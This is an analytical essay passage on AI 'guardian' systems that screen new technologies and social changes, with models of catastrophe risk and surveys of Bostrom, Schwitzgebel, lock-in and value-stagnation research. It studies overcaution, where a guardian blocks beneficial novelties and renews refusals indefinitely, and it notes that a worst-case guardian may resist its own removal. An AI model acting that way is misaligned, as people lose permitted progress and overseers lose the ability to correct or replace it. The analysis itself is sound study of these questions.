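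In the earlier example, the technology was worth −6, 9, 14, 19 or 34 under the five hypotheses, and the status quo was worth 10. The designers have to add a constant to all these values to make them positive before the guardian can take logarithms. If they add 10, the technology's average logarithm makes it equivalent to a guaranteed 18.8, which is less than the status quo's 20, so the guardian refuses it. If they add 20, the technology is equivalent to a guaranteed 31.1, which is more than the status quo's 30, so the guardian accepts it.

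The designers have to set the zero below the status quo, at a level they would regard as a disaster, and defend their choice. The mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining suggests a higher zero. He proposed maximizing the product of two people's gains, measured from what each would get without a deal, which for a guardian would be the status quo. A change would then have a valid score only if it was better under both hypotheses, which is the unanimity requirement again.

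### Small, reversible trials

If people can't judge a new thing in advance, they may be able to judge it after some of them have tried it. The guardian was in doubt because the new thing had a feature that was absent from training, and a trial provides examples of that feature. Participants can also compare life with and without the new thing, and the guardian can ask them about it.

In the earlier example, the technology has a known gain of 4 and an unseen feature worth −20, −5, 0, 5 or 20, each equally likely. Adopting it outright gains 4 on average. If a trial first revealed the feature's value, the guardian could reject the technology in the two cases where it would do net harm, and the average gain would be 7.4, ignoring the delay.

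A worst-case guardian would still refuse the trial, for the same reason it refuses full adoption. The chance to learn something doesn't change this, because in the worst case the guardian learns only that the technology is bad. Designers who want trials must therefore explicitly allow the guardian to take some risk, such as a small, fixed loss on any one trial. They also need to limit the total loss across trials, because many small losses could add up to great harm.

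Trials work best for effects that appear quickly and often. If 3,000 people take a new drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean a million cases among a billion users.

Some effects appear only when nearly everyone adopts the new thing. Chlorofluorocarbons came into use around 1930 as a refrigerant that was neither very poisonous nor flammable, and a trial in a thousand kitchens would have shown no harm. Chemists did not warn until 1974 that the gas could destroy the ozone layer. Social changes can also have such effects. If millions of couples choose the sex of their child, a society can end up with far more men than women, which a trial with a few couples would not show. Trials can also make good things look useless, as a trial of the telephone with two users would have done.

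Other trials can't be reversed. An organism that reproduces in the wild may continue to spread after the trial ends. Ending a trial that creates a digital mind may mean killing someone. Doctors testing artificial wombs could stop after the first hundred births, but they would need decades to learn how the children fared as adults. In all these cases, the guardian has to decide on the trial as carefully as it would on full adoption.

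### Blocking only specified harms

The designers could also change the burden of proof. The guardian would allow a new thing unless it was likely to cause a listed harm, rather than requiring it to be better under the guardian's reward hypotheses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives a way to do this when the guardian is unsure how the world works. The paper compares the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. The safe course is to listen to whichever member predicts the most harm, while giving less weight to members whose theories fit the evidence badly.

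The bound described earlier could easily exceed 100%, but the paper also has a stronger one. The guardian ranks its theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any of the kept theories gives as the bound.

Suppose four theories have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, and under them the chance that a new pesticide causes mass poisoning is 0.1%, 0.5%, 30% and 0%, respectively. The guardian's limit is 1%. With α = 0.1, it keeps only the top two theories, so its estimate is the highest chance among them, 0.5%, and it allows the pesticide. With α = 0.05, it also keeps the third, so its estimate rises to 30% and it blocks the pesticide. The guardian has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never dropping the true theory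 if α is less than δ times that theory's prior probability. For a prior of 0.5 and δ = 1%, this condition means α must be below 0.005.

The researchers tested such rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too high. A rule with α near zero forbade almost every lever, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near one, the rule rarely forbade anything and the machine often exploded. With α in between, the rule performed about as well as a simpler one that averaged over all the theories. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

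Even a rule that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per pull. Over 25 pulls at that level of risk, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. A guardian makes many more decisions than that. If it approved 1,000 inventions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 63%. So the designers should limit the total risk over the guardian's lifetime as well as the risk of each approval.

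Unlike the no-intervention guardian, a guardian with a harm limit doesn't consider possible benefits, so it would block the pathogen with the odd protein if a plausible theory predicted an epidemic. It would allow the gene therapy unless a theory it still took seriously linked the therapy to a listed harm.

A guardian that checks new things against a list of harms can miss harms that aren't on the list. In 1930, a guardian that checked refrigerants for poisoning and fire would have approved chlorofluorocarbons. Its estimates of both risks would have been correct, but it would have missed the damage to the ozone layer. A guardian that checked only for physical injuries would approve citizenship for copied minds, regardless of the effect on elections.

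The designers could write something broader, such as "serious harm to people or society". The paper allows harms to be described in ordinary language and treats different interpretations as different theories. But the guardian then follows the most cautious interpretation it still finds plausible. On one reading, an artificial womb seriously harms society by weakening the bond between mother and child. A broad definition can therefore bring back the refusals that the new burden of proof was meant to prevent. A narrow list suits a guardian meant mainly to stop a few known kinds of catastrophe, as long as other institutions guard against other harms.

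The remedies can support each other. A trial lets people see how something new works before the guardian asks for their judgment, and a harm limit can stop the trial if it goes badly. The table compares what each remedy would do alone.

| Remedy | Novelty it lets through | Good novelty it still blocks or delays | Harmful novelty it may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Things that people understand well enough to judge | Things on which nobody has a settled view, or that wait in a long queue | Things that people wrongly approve, or that look like approved ones |
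| Concept extrapolation | Things that split an old concept into parts people can choose between | Things that people's values don't yet cover | Things that the guardian presents in a flattering way |
| Adding logarithms | Things with large gains under some hypotheses and moderate losses under others | Things that score close to zero under any hypothesis | Things whose moderate losses turn out to be real |
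| Small trials | Things with quick, visible and reversible effects | Things that work only once many people use them | Things whose harm is slow, rare or appears only at scale |
| Limits on specified harms | Things that no plausible theory links to a listed harm | Things that an unlikely but unrefuted theory links to one | Things that cause a harm nobody listed |

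## Weighing blocked progress against an admitted catastrophe

Each of those remedies still blocks some good things and lets some harmful ones through, so the designers have to decide how much progress to give up to avoid a catastrophe. A small model shows what the answer depends on.

### A sum with 1,000 novelties

A civilization faces 1,000 novelties, each with an independent probability p of ending it. If it allows all of them, it survives with probability (1 − p)^1000. Let a future in which it allows everything and survives be worth 1, let extinction be worth 0, and let s be the value of a stagnant future in which it blocks everything. Assume for now that stagnation is perfectly safe. Blocking everything is then better than allowing everything only if

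s > (1 − p)^1000

At p = 0.0001 the right-hand side is 0.905, so a stagnant future would have to be worth more than 90% as much as an open one to justify blocking everything. At p = 0.001 it is 0.368, and someone fairly content with the present might well prefer to block everything.

A guardian that screens the novelties and removes 90% of the danger cuts p to a tenth. It will also refuse some good things, so it keeps only part of the open future's value. The last column shows how much of that value it must keep to be better than having no guardian.

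| p | Survival if everything is allowed | Survival with screening | Value that screening must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.01% |

The guardian could waste more than half the value of the open future at p = 0.001 and still be worth having, but only about 9% at p = 0.0001. Screening also compares well with blocking everything. If screening kept 80% of the value at p = 0.001, it would be worth 0.72, so blocking everything would be better only if s were above 0.72.

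The number 1,000 is arbitrary, and the result depends on it. If each novelty has the same probability p of being fatal, the first fatal one arrives after 1/p novelties on average, and screening only multiplies that number by ten. A civilization that hopes to keep inventing for millions of years needs p to fall over time.

### What the sum leaves out

The dangers are unlikely to be independent. If the novelties came in 100 groups of ten, and those in each group were either all fatal or all harmless, then p = 0.001 would give a survival chance of 0.905 instead of 0.368, because there would be only 100 separate chances of disaster.

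The danger of one invention also depends on the others. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. A pathogen may be deadly to one population and harmless to another that is immune. Long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield exists before many countries have them. A guardian can therefore change an invention's p by changing the order in which inventions arrive.

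Nobody knows p either, and putting its average into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that p is zero and a 10% chance that it is 0.01. The average is 0.001, which would suggest a survival chance of 0.368. The actual chance is 0.900, because there is a 90% chance of no danger at all. A worst-case guardian would make a larger error by assuming that p is 0.01, and would block everything if stagnation was worth even a ten-thousandth of an open future.

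Probably the worst assumption is that stagnation is safe. Suppose one novelty arrives each year, and existing dangers such as pandemics and nuclear weapons have a 0.05% chance each year of ending civilization. Civilization then has a 0.606 chance of surviving 1,000 years of a total block. If new inventions would quickly have removed those dangers, a total block at p = 0.001 is better only if s is above 0.61, rather than the 0.37 required if stagnation were safe. At p = 0.0001, a total block is worse even if stagnant life is as good as open life.

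It may also be impossible to screen out the danger without losing most of the benefits. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". For example, a search for insecticides led to the nerve agent tabun.

### The case for caution

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck, since it has taken no particular care.

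Bostrom's main example is an alternate history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but in the alternate history a piece of glass, some metal and a battery are enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

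The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people act from a wide range of motives. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A civilization could recover from that, so the probability of devastation is higher than the p in the model.

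Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* notes that people often misread him on this, and quotes his statement that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

This is a serious argument for having a guardian, but a weaker one for having one that avoids novelty. Bostrom looks mainly to policing and global governance, which could stop people from using a dangerous technology while most research continued. He would hold back only especially dangerous work, such as enriching uranium with lasers, and speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the weapons they protect against. This requires some way to recognise danger in advance, so he changes his urn metaphor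 to let a ball's texture give some clue to its colour. A guardian that refuses technologies because they are new ignores such clues about which ones are dangerous.

A cautious guardian would do best against accidents that nobody foresees. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Policing wouldn't help, because everyone involved would think the experiment was safe. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but he points out that the calculation could contain a hidden flaw. A guardian that refused every unprecedented experiment would prevent accidents caused by such flaws, but it would also block all the harmless experiments.

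In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a different case for caution. He argues that people could reduce the risk of extinction by designing very capable AI systems to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble system takes seriously the chance that someone who disagrees with it is right, as a philosophy professor can with a student. A cautious one takes a small step, waits to see how others react, and reassesses. A multilateral one seeks approval from others, including differently designed AI systems, before it acts.

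He objects to the idea that an agent should bring about whatever outcome it calculates to be best, because every agent would then be deciding for the whole world. If 99% of people think a drastic step would be a mistake but one dissenter can take it alone, the dissenter gets their way. The problem grows with the number of agents. If each of 50 AI systems had an independent 2% chance of wrongly favouring the step, there would be a 64% chance that at least one took it.

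Schwitzgebel cites Edmund Burke as one precedent. Responding to the French Revolution, Burke argued that existing institutions have proved themselves over time, while sudden change has wide and unforeseeable effects. Schwitzgebel adds that even superintelligent systems may be unable to foresee the effects of their actions when they interact, because predicting another system might require carrying out all of its reasoning.

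The other precedent is ancient Daoism, which on Schwitzgebel's reading finds value in the patterns of the world as they are and distrusts anyone who intrudes on them. He imagines a superintelligence that regards people much as a nature lover regards wild animals. In the comments, Jared Harris objects that such a system might start to preserve the natural beauty of human life against people's wishes, or manage them invisibly. Schwitzgebel is inclined to agree. This system would share the starting-world guardian's fault, because someone other than the humans would decide what may change.

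Schwitzgebel's caution also applies mainly to the AI system's own actions, so a humble guardian would hesitate to close a field of research worldwide, just as it would hesitate to release a new organism. His argument supports small steps and wide consultation whether the guardian is advancing a technology or blocking it, and it doesn't support treating the guardian's own refusals as the safe option.

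### How long a refusal could last

Bostrom also warns in his paper of the opposite danger, permanent stagnation. He uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies as well as machines, so stopping all of it would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. In the model, this amounts to claiming that s is close to zero.

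Human institutions have never managed to stop change for long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that an institution run by AI systems could. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Such an institution could store its values digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. It could refer hard or unfamiliar decisions to a fresh copy of an AI system with the original values. It could also put a decision to a majority vote of many copies. If each of five copies had an independent 10% chance of having drifted from the original values, the chance that most of them had drifted would be under 1%.

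They think an institution like this could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it also had unchallenged military and economic power. Natural disasters big enough to destroy it are rare, and it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a rival from forming. They argue that this is feasible but don't claim that it is likely. They also see a benefit, because people who want liberal democracy to last may need some of the same methods.

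The methods are worrying in a guardian because they would preserve its mistakes along with its values. A majority vote among copies removes random drift but not an error they all share. Consulting a fresh copy is also the opposite of asking people, since the copy answers questions about an unfamiliar world using the values of the old one. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a very conservative institution might halt philosophy, or technology and social change in general, to avoid situations where its original values gave no clear answer. They add that this could leave it stuck on Earth when the planet becomes uninhabitable. So even a guardian that aimed only to survive would have a reason to allow some inventions.

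### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

The value of a stagnant future depends on what it preserves. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably guilty of a serious, large-scale wrong that it hasn't recognised. Nearly every earlier society was guilty of one, and most thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people.

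His other argument is that a society can be wrong in very many ways. It may be mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them, how to punish, or what it owes to the poor and to future people. If someone is 95% confident on each of 15 independent questions like these, the chance of being right on all of them is 0.95^15, or about 46%. If the answers were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be 95%, and if no two mistakes could occur together, it would be 25%. Williams thinks the true list is much longer than 15 and that many of the possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently.

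This last point is awkward for a worst-case guardian. When mistakes are possible in both directions, every change is wrong under some hypothesis, so the guardian leaves things as they are, and any wrong in the present arrangement continues. Williams wants society to urgently pursue the intellectual progress that would reveal such mistakes, and to keep resources and flexibility in reserve to correct them quickly. His argument is meant for people who believe in moral facts that a whole society can miss. People who don't will be less troubled by it, though they may still expect to change their minds.

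A guardian trained on the world of 1800, with good records, would have had small precedents for abolishing slavery and giving women the vote, the two reforms it is usually said it would have blocked. Pennsylvania had passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, and France had abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, though Napoleon restored it in 1802. In New Jersey, some women who owned property could vote until 1807.

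A starting-world guardian would have had no example of a world without slavery, or of a country where all women voted. It would have allowed these only if every one of its hypotheses favoured them, so a single hypothesis that gave great weight to the property of slave owners would have stopped abolition.

But much of the trouble would have come from the designers. If they had been planters, they would have seen both free and slave labour in training and written a proxy that kept the plantations going. The guardian would then have correctly inferred, with fair confidence, that its designers approved of slavery, so making it less cautious about novelty wouldn't have helped. Enslaved people in the Caribbean would have written a very different proxy.

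The analogy needs care for two more reasons. People choose abolition and women's suffrage as examples because they approve of them, but the same guardian might have stopped forced sterilization laws and the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. And neither reform had any real chance of ending civilization, so the comparison is a good argument for quickly allowing social reforms with a tiny p, but not for quickly allowing new pathogens.

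### When institutions wait for people and people wait for machines

An AI system can slow social change without a guardian's powers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The model represents values as positions in a space. At each step, people move towards the values that suit current conditions, with strength w, and towards their assistant's picture of their values, with strength α. The assistant updates this picture at rate λ. Because it has learned from the past, it pulls people back towards older values.

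In one version, institutions also move towards the average person's values, at rate κ. If outside pressures such as new technology would change social norms at speed v₀, the actual speed settles at

v = v₀ / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

With the paper's default values of α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, and κ set to 0.05 for illustration, norms change at a third of v₀. Without the assistants' influence, they would change at half of v₀, because institutions would still wait for people who lag behind. With α = 0.5, the speed drops to a seventh of v₀. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because the assistants hold back people and people hold back institutions.

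However, this is a slowdown, and the formula never reaches zero while λ is positive. A simulation in which conditions change suddenly also shows a slowdown. An appendix proves that any displacement caused by such a shock eventually fades, although the strongly influenced population still appears stuck with outdated values when the simulation stops after 150 steps. People keep using their assistants because they and the assistants still agree. With the default rates, the slowest-fading part of the displacement halves about every 32 steps at α = 0.1 and every 89 steps at α = 0.5.

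The result changes if the assistants never update. With λ set to zero in the same equations and the other values at their defaults, social norms move about as far as outside pressure would take them in 30 steps, then stop completely. A guardian with fixed values resembles this case more than the others, although it would hold people back by refusing permission rather than by influencing what they want.

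Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence and letting it learn faster whenever a person's values fall behind current conditions. This works well in their model, but it requires a measurement of the values that suit current conditions, and nobody has one. They admit that the model treats every change in norms as an improvement, and that attachment to old values could protect people against, for example, an erosion of human rights. The model's bias is thus the opposite of the one in Lavaland, where everything new was bad.

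*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026; first posted in December 2025) makes a more general case against fixed values. It combines three old philosophical problems. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale. And a powerful AI system changes the world until the concepts in its instructions no longer fit. For example, designers may tell an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. If users later become emotionally attached to the assistant, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the instruction doesn't distinguish that approval from any other.

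Researchers have partial answers to each problem, but Spizzirri argues that the answers undermine each other when the specification is closed, meaning that it no longer changes in response to what it governs. Retraining every month doesn't solve this, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. Keeping many reward hypotheses doesn't solve it either if the features stay the same. By this standard an IRD guardian is closed, however uncertain it is, because it is uncertain only about how to weight a fixed list of features.

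The alternative would be an "open" system that can revise both its goals and its concepts through continuing contact with people. Spizzirri concedes that this may be a name for a solution nobody has yet, and that such a system could drift or be manipulated. Manipulation is a serious worry for a guardian, since anyone who wanted to release a weapon would try to change its values first. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. A guardian that only blocks a short list of physical harms is closer to such a tool than one that judges how people should live.

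### Delay, removal and more than one guardian

A temporary refusal gives up much less than a permanent one. If a civilization has 1,000 years ahead of it and benefits arrive evenly, a ten-year halt loses 1% of the total. The halt would be worth that loss if people used the time to build defences that cut p in half. Starting from p = 0.001, this would raise the survival chance from 0.368 to 0.606. If p stayed the same, the halt would lose the 1% without improving the chance of survival.

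A delay in progress can be terrible for the people alive during it. Williams cites Bostrom's remark that delaying a cure for old age by one year would lead to more deaths than Canada has people.

Delays can also turn into prohibitions. Suppose a guardian reviews each refusal every ten years and renews it nine times out of ten. After a century, about 35% of its refusals would still stand. A guardian whose doubts never shrink might renew every time. An expiry date helps only if the technology or practice then goes ahead unless someone has found evidence of harm. That rule would be reckless for a pathogen, which is a reason to set different expiry rules for different kinds of refusal.

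Removing the guardian entirely limits the damage from errors it can't see. If people had a 5% chance each decade of removing a guardian that had gone wrong, its rule would last 200 years on average, a tiny part of a million-year future. But removal also ends the guardian's screening, so the dangers it held back return unless people have found other protection. The power to remove the guardian has to lie outside its authority, since a worst-case guardian may resist losing its position.

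With several guardians, the result depends on how they combine their verdicts. In the table, each guardian blocks 30% of good novelties and allows 10% of fatal ones, and their errors are independent. The last three columns show the civilization's chance of surviving 1,000 novelties multiplied by the share of good ones it keeps.

| Arrangement | Good blocked | Fatal allowed | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
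|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| One guardian | 30% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Three, all must approve | 65.7% | 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Three, majority decides | 21.6% | 2.8% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Three, one approval is enough | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

A majority vote of three guardians makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single guardian and scores better at every level of danger. Requiring all three to approve is safest, but it blocks so many good things that it scores worse than a majority vote even at p = 0.01. When the danger is low, approval from any one of the three should be enough.

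For anything that spreads, guardians with separate territories would work like the last row, because if one of them permits a pathogen, the others' refusals are useless. For a new form of marriage or a new medicine, separate territories are an advantage, because guardians that refuse it can learn from what happens where it is permitted, as rival drug regulators do today.

All of this depends on the guardians making different mistakes. Three copies of one system, or three systems trained on the same records by people who think alike, would mostly block and allow the same things. A majority vote would then be little better than one guardian's decision, but the agreement would look like confirmation. To get the benefit, designers have to choose different training cases and features for each guardian, and have different people write the proxies.
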